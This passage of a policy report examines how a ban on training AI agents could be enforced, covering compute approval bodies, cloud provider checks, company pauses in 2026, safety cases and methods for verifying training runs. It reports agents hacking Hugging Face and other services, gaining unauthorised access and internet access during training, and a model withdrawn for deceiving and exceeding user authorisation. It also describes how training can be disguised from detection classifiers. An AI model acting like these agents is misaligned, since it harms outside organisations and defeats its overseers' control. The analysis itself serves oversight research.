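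The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider has to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. It may consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, among other factors, so agency has some influence on how strictly the Act applies. But the Act doesn't ban training general-purpose models, and a definition broad enough to be tolerable for requiring paperwork and safety tests would be much harder to defend as the basis for a ban.

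Anyone who modifies another company's model may also become a provider. Under the guidelines' indicative threshold, this happens if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, and the provider's duties then cover only the modification. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is one third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other model. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications at the time would reach the threshold.

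Training that turns a model into an agent would usually fall far below it. Take the example with a hundred billion weights and $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, for which one third is $2 \times 10^{24}$. In RL, the model takes about two operations per weight to generate each token and about six more to learn from it, or $8 \times 10^{11}$ in all. The modifier could therefore train on

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{24}}{8 \times 10^{11}} = 2.5 \times 10^{12}$$

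tokens before reaching the limit. That is about 59 million attempts at jobs as long as those in Xiao and colleagues' collection, which averaged 42,400 tokens each.

Published training runs support the same conclusion. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 used about 5% as many chip-hours as training the base model, so it would have had to be more than six times larger to reach the one-third threshold. Xiao and colleagues' training on 78 records used about $7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per pass. The lowest fallback threshold, about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, is nearly 5,000 times higher, and a scaffold uses no training compute.

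The largest companies can exceed the one-third threshold. In 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with RL "at pretraining scale". But xAI was developing its own model, and the guidelines treat all of a provider's work on a model as part of the same life cycle, so xAI had a provider's duties anyway. The gap mainly affects outsiders who download an openly available model and train it to act. They may have other duties under the Act, depending on what they use the agent for, but this training alone would rarely make them providers of a general-purpose model.

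Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. A limit of 0.01% of the original compute would be $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in the example, enough to train the model on a billion tokens. That limit would cover a law firm adapting a model to its archive of contracts but miss a run on a few million tokens of well-chosen agent records. Weil and colleagues think a regulator can avoid duplicate paperwork by covering only one of several similar models, but that rules against specific risks may have to extend to models derived from others, including models trained to copy a larger model's answers.

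American lawmakers are also working on rules for modified models. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Obernolte lists "material modification" as a defined term. A ban on agents should judge whether a modification is material by what it enables the model to do. A statute could require approval for any training of a capable model on long tasks that involve operating a computer, however little compute the training uses. A separate rule could cover scaffolds. Officials would then have to find training runs small enough to fit on a few chips, which is much harder than finding a data centre.

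## Approving computing power before training starts

A ban on some training runs needs officials who can examine a planned run and stop it before it starts. Under *compute approval*, a developer must get permission from a named body before using more than a set amount of computing power. Proposals describe similar bodies under various names, and "compute-approval committee" isn't an established term. The most detailed proposal is the Coalition Technical Body in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would keep a register of chips, license training runs and send inspectors.

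### How the approving body would work

A director-general would head the body for four years, renewable once. The United States and China would have to agree on the appointment, and either could veto the body's decisions. A training run would go through four stages:

1. Registration. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country lists every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100 chips. The list gives the location, type and number of the chips and how they are connected. The country updates it at least every 90 days.
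2. Application. Before any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the developer's government submits all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total operations. Officials read the data under supervision, and the developer keeps a log of what they open.
3. Decision. American and Chinese inspectors go to the data centre and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training starts, and either can demand changes.
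4. Monitoring. The body can request copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work together on a job, so an owner can't avoid registration by spreading them over several buildings. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find an undeclared data centre with around 10,000 H100s. To find smaller ones, governments would rely on sales records, the police and interviews with technicians.

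The rules also have to define what counts as one operation. Developers can often save time by using less precise numbers. The draft therefore counts the operations actually performed or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

The body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and even let them exceed the upper limit. These exemptions would make the ban less wasteful but would also give companies a reason to describe their models as medical.

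The Sanders and Casar bill would give similar powers to a single government. According to MeriTalk (2026), a board of AI experts would advise the new federal agency, which would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. One agency could decide faster than two rival governments. Under the double veto in the MIRI draft, neither country could quietly approve a dangerous run by one of its own companies, but either could block a harmless run to hold the other back.

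### What an application should contain

Code, data and size are enough to enforce a limit on size. A committee that had to keep agents from being trained would need to examine the purpose of the run more closely. Its application form could ask for:

- the data, including any records of agents at work
- the training objective, and the code that calculates any reward
- the tasks the model will attempt, how long they last and which tools it can use
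- the number of weights, tokens, operations and chips
- the planned tests, and the results that would stop the run
- who will receive the weights afterwards.

Officials would need to read the reward code and the tasks most closely. A developer could replace a program that marks answers to mathematics problems with one that checks whether a simulated server is working again, without changing the model, the chips or the total number of operations. The MIRI draft lets officials approve a set of small modifications in advance, so that a developer needn't stop whenever a setting changes. Under a ban on agents, that set shouldn't include changes to the reward or the tasks.

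The committee would need members who can read training code, specialists in computer security, and engineers who know how to turn a model into an agent. Lawyers could judge whether the plan complies with the statute, but they would need the engineers to tell them what the plan would likely produce.

### How a data centre could enforce the decision

Many developers rent their computing power, so the owner of the chips can enforce a refusal to approve training. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US cloud companies adopt a practice from banking. The companies would verify the identity of customers who use large amounts of computing power, keep records, report those who fit a high-risk profile and deny access to those the government names. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting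 their AI chips.

They point out that cloud companies could act as a checkpoint for later rules, though their own scheme isn't a permit system. A permit could name the customer, the cluster and a number of chip-hours. The cloud company would start the job only after receiving the permit and cut off access once the customer had used up the hours. A government can't do this with a chip it has allowed a company to export.

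The cloud company already knows most of what it needs to estimate the size of a run. If $n$ chips run for $t$ seconds, each has a maximum speed of $r$ operations per second, and the customer's software achieves a fraction $u$ of that speed, the total is

$$C = n\,t\,r\,u.$$

The customer's bill is based on the number of chips $n$ and the time $t$, and the manufacturer publishes the maximum speed $r$, but the utilization $u$ depends on how efficient the customer's software is. A job of 417,000 H100-hours comes to about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at 40% of maximum speed, but about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ at full speed, which is over the MIRI limit. The permit would have to specify which figure counts.

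A customer could also divide a job between several cloud companies, so Egan and Heim want the companies to cooperate with one another and with the government. They suggest that large technology companies might have to keep the same records on the chips they use themselves. Such a company would be both the applicant and the owner of the data centre, so an outside inspector would have to be able to stop the job. They add that an AI model could try to rent more computing power for itself, which is another reason to verify that each customer is a real legal entity.

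These checks would show who used the chips and how much, but the bill for training an oracle can be identical to the bill for training an agent. The cloud company could therefore enforce the committee's decision, but it couldn't make that decision itself.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested licensing specialist knowledge instead. Regulators would approve specialist models in fields such as virology or materials science, and require dangerous knowledge to be erased from them or restricted to users with security clearance. Anyone could build the general language models that connect these models, as long as they left deep specialist knowledge out of the training data. Developers might show they had done so with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. The commenter wanted to prevent misuse without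 letting a few licensed companies control AI.

The scheme would suit a government that mainly fears biological weapons. It is a poor fit for a ban on agents, because people could build the connecting model most freely, and that model selects which specialist to use and what to do next.

### One application: a predictor without reinforcement learning

Suppose a firm wants to train a text predictor with 20 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, this takes $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is in the middle band of the MIRI agreement. A thousand H100s would finish in about 17 days. In its application, the firm promises not to use reinforcement learning (RL).

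Under Cohen and colleagues' ban, the committee would have no obvious reason to refuse approval, because predicting text isn't long-term planning. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could refuse if the firm used an unlisted technique or gave them too little access to its data. A law that covered agent-enabling systems would add another reason to refuse, because the finished model might do useful agent work with only a scaffold.

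The committee could also approve the run with conditions, such as removing records of agents' work from the training data. These records can move a model towards agency, and the promise not to use RL doesn't rule them out. The filter would miss some, because people have published a great many of them.

Approval might also require testing the model as it develops. Going from $10^{22}$ to $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP takes just under six doublings, so testing at each doubling would mean about six tests. Engineers would connect each copy to the best available scaffold and see how much of a job it could do. They would also have to test the finished model before the firm could use it, since developers often save their best data for the last stage of training.

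The committee should also require a new permit for any further training, however small. The MIRI draft appears to treat each later run separately and exempts those below $10^{22}$ FLOP. By the earlier estimate for RL, the exemption would allow about 60 billion tokens of further training for this model, enough for 1.5 million attempts at jobs as long as those in Xiao and colleagues' collection. The firm could keep its promise during the approved run and then train the model as an agent without a new permit.

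Releasing the model's weights needs its own rule. The committee could require the firm to keep them in a named data centre and record every copy. If it lets the firm publish them, conditions on later training become very hard to enforce, because anyone can download the model and change it. The committee should therefore decide whether to allow publication based on what skilled outsiders could turn the model into, whatever the firm intends.

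Some of the information the committee needs doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Developers can often forecast how accurately a model will predict text, but that is different from knowing which jobs it could complete. The committee also can't test scaffolds that nobody has invented. Scher, who led the writing of the MIRI draft, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that it is difficult to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work.

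Even a finished model can behave unexpectedly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long jobs that the company let some employees use. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, then restored limited access. A committee could make a permit provisional in the same way, but it would still need technical proof that the firm was following the approved plan.

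### What nuclear licensing suggests

Nuclear regulators have long decided in advance whether companies may build reactors. American law traditionally required a utility to get one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. Similarly, an AI developer might need one permit to train a model and another to release it. The weakness of this arrangement is that the regulator might not refuse permission until after the owner has spent the money. A Long Island utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, which never entered commercial operation because local and state officials insisted that people couldn't evacuate the area safely.

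Since 1989, a utility has also been able to apply for a combined licence, which specifies in advance the tests the finished reactor must pass. An AI committee could do the same by agreeing before training on the results that would prevent release. This would make it harder for the committee or the firm to change the standard once the firm had an expensive model. But withholding a model that fails is less safe than leaving a failed reactor idle, because somebody can steal the model.

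Delay would be a bigger problem for AI. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia waited nearly four years for their combined licence, from March 2008 to February 2012. If the computation needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds each year, the firm's planned model would need 81 times less after four years. Anyone could then match it with about $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, below the level at which the MIRI draft requires a permit. The draft's research restrictions might slow this trend, but a committee would still have to decide in weeks, or lower its thresholds while applicants waited.

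Nuclear regulators also have much more theory to rely on than an AI committee would. They can calculate how a reactor will respond to many kinds of failure, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at operating plants. An AI committee would have to recruit from a small group of specialists, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate and can earn far more there.

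This could lead to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Even after this split, the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection in 2001. Workers later found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded that a desire to save the company money had strongly influenced the decision.

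According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could supply expertise that governments lack, but if a public committee simply adopted its standards, the companies applying for computing power would in effect decide what they had to prove.

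### What agents did outside their permitted scope in 2026

No committee of this kind has reviewed a large training run, but in 2026 companies had to decide which of their own runs to stop. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during tests. In September, another OpenAI research model got limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

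These incidents are evidence for controlling development as well as release. The Claude models were being tested, and the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that was in RL training and that OpenAI never meant to release. A committee that only approved public products would not have reviewed it.

But a committee reviewing training plans might have approved it. In many of the training environments, OpenAI hadn't given the agents internet access or a way to communicate with one another, so an honest application would have described those agents as isolated. To find the problem, reviewers would have needed to try to break the isolation themselves or watch the run closely.

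### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's first measure after the attack applied to models that were already trained. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

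The same post announced that OpenAI had paused RL for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this "deployment-focused" RL. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold and continued smaller runs to gather evidence about whether the largest would be safe.

Anthropic's position changed during August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic said in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments (the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks) for several weeks. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic thought only some of its environments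 needed new protection.

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The table shows how each scope, as worded, would apply to an oracle that learns mathematics by RL without tools and to an agent that a company trains only for internal research.

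| Scope | Length | Mathematics oracle | Internal research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: model use that could run code or reach the internet | ended workload by workload | not covered | covered |
| OpenAI, August: RL on latest models "intended for deployment" | two weeks | covered if intended for release | not covered |
| Anthropic, August: higher-risk RL environments | several weeks | probably not covered | covered if Anthropic rated its tasks higher-risk |
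| OpenAI, September: tool use "defined broadly" | 11 days | unclear | covered if among the most capable models |

OpenAI's August wording is the worst at singling out agents. It depends on what the company plans to do with the model, so it could cover a harmless oracle and miss the kind of research model that attacked Hugging Face. The separate hold on the largest run depends on size, so it also singles out agents poorly. OpenAI's other restrictions partly filled the gap, but a law that copied only the August wording would not include them.

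Anthropic's scope comes closest to what a ban on agent training needs, because it concerns the tasks a model learns from. It would let a developer continue RL on short questions but not on long jobs with access to computers. But without a list of the features that make an environment risky, a committee couldn't apply "higher-risk" consistently, and the company that wanted to do the training would classify its own tasks.

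Tool use is easier to check. An inspector can see whether a model has access to a web browser or can run programs. But a broad definition of tools may include a calculator, and a narrow one could let developers avoid the rule by calling their tools something else. OpenAI's sentence is also ambiguous, because "with tool-use" may apply to training and evaluation or only to inference. A company can settle such questions in an internal message, but a law that carries prison terms would need to settle them before it was enforced.

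All four scopes would allow ordinary pretraining, unless the September sentence is read as stopping all training. The firm with the text predictor could probably have kept training under all of them. The companies acted as though the immediate danger came from RL and tool access, which fits the case for treating oracles differently. But they were responding to particular accidents and weren't trying to decide whether a predictor could later become an agent.

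### What had resumed by December

The two-week pause was already over when OpenAI announced it, and the company restarted its largest RL run on 28 August. The September pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems and then closed the escape routes they found, The Tribune reports. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access.

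By December, OpenAI had resumed training under tighter conditions. Anthropic had described its pause as lasting several weeks, and it released a leading new model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in internal tests that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. But thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. To prevent such reuse, a committee would need authority over later training as well as release.

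### Safety cases for training runs

Besides describing its own pauses, OpenAI said on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

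Other industries have long used safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines in terms of whether a system is safe enough to deploy. Making a safety case for a training run is harder because the system is still changing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, which it defines to include training and fine-tuning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

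OpenAI's guidelines describe something close to an approval committee inside the company. 卜 explains the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team has to explain how it trains the model to behave as intended, how it isolates the model, and how it monitors the run. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

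A public committee could use the dissenting report with little change. The report would partly make up for officials' lack of specialists by giving them an expert critique to start from, although its author would still work for the applicant. The rule that any reviewer can say no resembles the double veto in the MIRI draft. But the reviewers at OpenAI all answer to the company whose schedule they would be delaying. The guidelines should reduce this conflict of interest, but not remove it, by making senior leaders responsible for the safety case in their performance reviews and giving auditors enough access to check it.

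The guidelines would also stop a run that became unsafe after approval. A discovery that undermines the safety case, such as a security flaw, would trigger a plan to pause every affected run. A run would also pause automatically if staff didn't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time. In August, OpenAI had only expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It estimated that monitoring an activity increased the computing power used by about 20%.

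OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. Its September statement covers only RL runs, so a firm that promised to train a predictor without RL wouldn't have to write a safety case. A ban meant to address agent-enabling systems would need to require a safety case earlier, or at least before the firm begins any later training.

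### Stopping by choice and stopping by law

The pauses of 2026 show that a large developer can stop selected training quickly and sort its workloads by risk. They provide little evidence about whether a government could make an unwilling developer do so, because OpenAI chose what to stop, wrote the conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard", but the company itself decides which systems those are. A committee would face applicants who disagreed with it and might hide training runs or describe them misleadingly.

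Outsiders have also confirmed only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An approval system would have to verify such fixes before training resumed.

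The effects of a slowdown lasting a few weeks are a poor guide to the effects of a permanent ban. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that product work, most deployment and most research continued during the August measures. OpenAI could keep selling its existing agents and expected to train better ones soon. A permanent ban would stop it from training better ones, so investors and employees might react very differently.

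Competition could make a public ban harder or easier than a voluntary pause. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told The Verge that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". A law that bound every competitor would remove much of that disadvantage, and some company leaders have said they would accept such terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. The 2026 pauses didn't test that offer, because each company set its own terms and its rivals could carry on.

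## Verifying what a training run did

A permit sets out what a developer may train, but someone still has to check what the developer actually ran on the chips. *Verified training* refers to methods a developer can use to prove this to an outsider, ideally without revealing secrets.

An inspector may want to know whether a large run took place, whether it followed the procedure the developer declared, and whether the resulting model is an agent. A method for checking one of these may be useless for another. Researchers have made the most progress on the first two, but a ban on agents depends most on the third.

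### Snapshots, transcripts and a register of chips

The first full scheme came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chinchilla is a language model that took about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Governments track specialised AI chips from the factory to each owner.
2. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the network's weights that is in its memory. It also computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the copy, and stores it where the owner can't alter it.
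3. The developer keeps a *transcript* of the run, containing the training data, the settings and the weights at regular intervals.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The inspectors test the transcript, for example by rerunning short stretches of the training.

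The scheme works because the data and settings almost completely determine the weights. One chip's share of the weights is a list of millions or billions of numbers. If a developer had secretly trained a model on server repairs, they would have to find an innocent run that produced the same list to hide this. Shavit thinks this would plausibly be very difficult, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

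An authentic transcript would contain much of what an approval committee needs. Shavit says an inspector could learn from it the total number of operations, the contents of the data and the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning (RL). As an example, he describes a rule that a model trained with more than a set amount of RL for writing code can't exceed a set score on certain tests. Such a rule would be close to a ban on agents above a capability limit.

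Inspectors wouldn't have to visit every chip. If a fraction $x$ of an owner's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, and inspectors choose $s$ chips at random, the chance that they find at least one is

$$1 - (1 - x)^s.$$

When 1% of the chips hold evidence, about 230 inspections give a 90% chance of finding some, whether the owner has ten thousand chips or a million. Shavit's full formula also accounts for the length of the run and how often the chips record their memory. For a hypothetical world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

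Small runs are much harder to catch. One H100 at full speed could complete a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP in about four months, so nearly all of a large owner's chips would hold no evidence of it. By Shavit's formula, checking 100,000 H100s for runs that small would take about 765,000 inspections a year, or seven to eight per chip. He acknowledges that the scheme doesn't apply to small runs, and that people could do serious harm by fine-tuning existing large models.

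Even large runs are hard to verify. The chips used for training can also simulate the climate, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a network. Manufacturers had also already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit concluded that the scheme would have to leave out some chips for the time being and could verify only what happened on the rest.

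### Checking the training data

An inspector could test a transcript by repeating the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper test based on memorisation. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well. Let $L(d, W)$ be the prediction error of weights $W$ on passage $d$, and let $\bar{L}(W)$ be their average error on text that the developer kept out of training. The amount of memorisation is

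$$M(d, W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d, W).$$

If the transcript puts a passage between Monday's saved weights and Tuesday's, $M$ for that passage should jump in Tuesday's weights and then gradually fade. An invented transcript would probably put many of the jumps in the wrong places. Choi and his co-authors found the expected pattern in GPT-2 and in the Pythia family of language models, including one with a billion weights. Their checks took as little as 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. The developer also has to commit in advance to the order of the data and the random starting point, which makes it harder to invent a transcript afterwards.

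Choi and colleagues present these tests as an opening proposal and say they aren't provably robust. The inspector has to see the data and the weights, which a rival country might refuse to show. Checks that use little compute will also almost certainly miss a false claim about only a few data points. That may not matter much in pretraining, where a few examples among trillions of tokens would probably have little effect. It matters more in post-training, where Xiao and colleagues made a model a much better agent with just 78 records.

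### Proving a run without revealing it

The developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had followed the declared procedure while keeping its data and weights secret. An inspector could check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it would take far longer. *Verde* (2025) estimates that computing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

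Proofs of fine-tuning take less computation if the developer changes only a small part of the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed and the developer trains a much smaller set of added weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, lists earlier training results. The largest is a proof of a single LoRA step on a model with 13 billion weights, which took about 250 seconds. By then, proofs of full training had reached only networks with tens of millions of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step, and less than a fifth of a second to check the final proof on a laptop. At those speeds, a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four days to prove. At 250 seconds a step, it would take about a month.

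This is fairly good news for a ban on agents, because a short fine-tuning run can turn an oracle into an agent with little compute, and short fine-tuning runs are the ones developers are closest to being able to prove. But a developer can only prove a run that it declares. Proof that a firm fine-tuned its model on medical questions doesn't rule out a second, undeclared run on server repairs.

Liang and colleagues verify the finished model's performance instead of its training. The developer first commits to the finished weights cryptographically, so that it can't substitute others later. The auditor then picks test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations that the researchers measured took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

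An auditor could use records of agents at work as the test passages. A model that predicted them unusually well would probably have learned something about doing such jobs. But predicting a record is easier than doing the job, because the model's mistakes don't affect the text it is given next.

An earlier estimate was that a proof for full-scale pretraining would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could reduce the developer's extra cost to between 2% and 10%. The developer would publish fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and many intermediate results, while independent devices recorded the traffic between its computers. The developer would then have to prove only the parts that an auditor selected.

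They expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months. They haven't measured the complete system's performance, and they list 13 unsolved problems, including reinforcement learning, which the design doesn't yet cover.

### What a true record leaves open

If all of this works and the firm with the 20-billion-weight text predictor supplies a transcript that passes every test, the inspector knows that the firm stayed within the permitted size, trained on approved text and kept its promise not to use RL, but not whether the model can do an agent's work. One of the pretrained models that Qin and colleagues tested solved 34% of its software tasks with only a scaffold, and even a perfect record of its training wouldn't have revealed this.

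A transcript that shows training for long tasks is strong evidence that the developer was building an agent, but the absence of such training is much weaker evidence that the model is only an oracle.

A ban on agents would therefore need tests of the finished model as well. Verified training makes those tests more trustworthy, because the inspector could use the hashes to detect whether a dishonest developer had handed over a weaker model than the one it trained. The inspector's engineers could then run a conversion test on the real weights, although a failed attempt wouldn't prove that the model was hard to convert.

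Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They write that even if inspectors can confirm that a model stayed below a set number of operations or a set score, somebody has to determine separately whether that limit addresses the danger.

### Telling reinforcement learning from ordinary use

If a ban permits people to use existing models but forbids them to train agents, inspectors need to tell the two activities apart from outside. RL makes this difficult, because a model's attempts at its training tasks take the same kind of computation as answering customers.

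By the earlier estimate, generating a token takes two operations per weight and learning from it takes six. If the model makes ten attempts for each one it learns from, generation accounts for 77% of the operations. Its share of the chips' time can be even larger, because a model that writes one token at a time uses a chip less efficiently.

Several studies from 2026 tried to detect training from physical measurements. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and built a classifier that identified training correctly 98.2% of the time. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, in which the operator had disguised the training in a way the classifier hadn't encountered.

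The classifier also gave a false alarm on about 3% of runs that weren't training. If one chip in a hundred were training illegally and the others were serving customers, only about a quarter of the alarms would be real.

These readings come from the operator's own machine, so an inspector would need some protection against false ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead used an external probe on the power supply of a single H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the weight update.

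They also tried several ways of disguising training. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% for the most difficult disguise, but rose to at least 98% after they added a rule. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

A meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. In conventional large-scale training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results roughly once a second, so the site's electricity use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

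A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an inspector who reacted to every alarm would face about three false alarms a day at each site. The researchers therefore combined the periods and aimed for one false alarm per thousand runs. After a day, they still caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

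All the power readings in this study came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so they built their own model of ordinary use. They also point out that the meter detects a regular rhythm, which some bulk processing of requests could produce too.

These results are less relevant to agents than their accuracy suggests. Rahman and Tajdari list their training runs by type, and RL is not among them. Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings all come from forms of fine-tuning, and Kimpson and colleagues' simulation does not model RL separately. A classifier that looks for weight updates or a steady rhythm might miss the long periods in which an RL run only generates attempts, though it might still recognise the updates when they come. The published accuracy figures don't show how well such a classifier would detect RL.

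Telling training apart from ordinary use may get harder. Classification works only while the two have distinct signatures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that these could converge. An online essay, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, argues that current methods of checking ordinary use might not slow RL much, because so much of RL is the same computation. The essay relies on reasoning and rough estimates and includes no experiment on an RL run.

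Checking the model's outputs may be more effective. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a verifier who knows certain details of the hardware and software can reproduce a model's outputs exactly. An inspector could rerun a sample of requests on the declared model and compare the results. RL keeps changing the weights, so text from a partly trained model should often fail to match. This would distinguish RL from ordinary use by showing whether the declared model produced the text, which power readings don't show. However, a match wouldn't show whether anyone later trained a model on the text, and the method would need to be tested on a real RL run.

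### Six approaches and how ready they are

Verifiers would not have to rely on a single method. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent approaches to verifying an international agreement.

| Approach | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain and countries may have to replace insecure chips |
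| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips after more work on the devices and the analysis |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power or other physical quantities, and trusted computers recheck samples of the work | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and have a reason to do so | Relatively simple and close to ready, with uncertain effectiveness |
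| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Relatively simple, but depends on how well people can lie |
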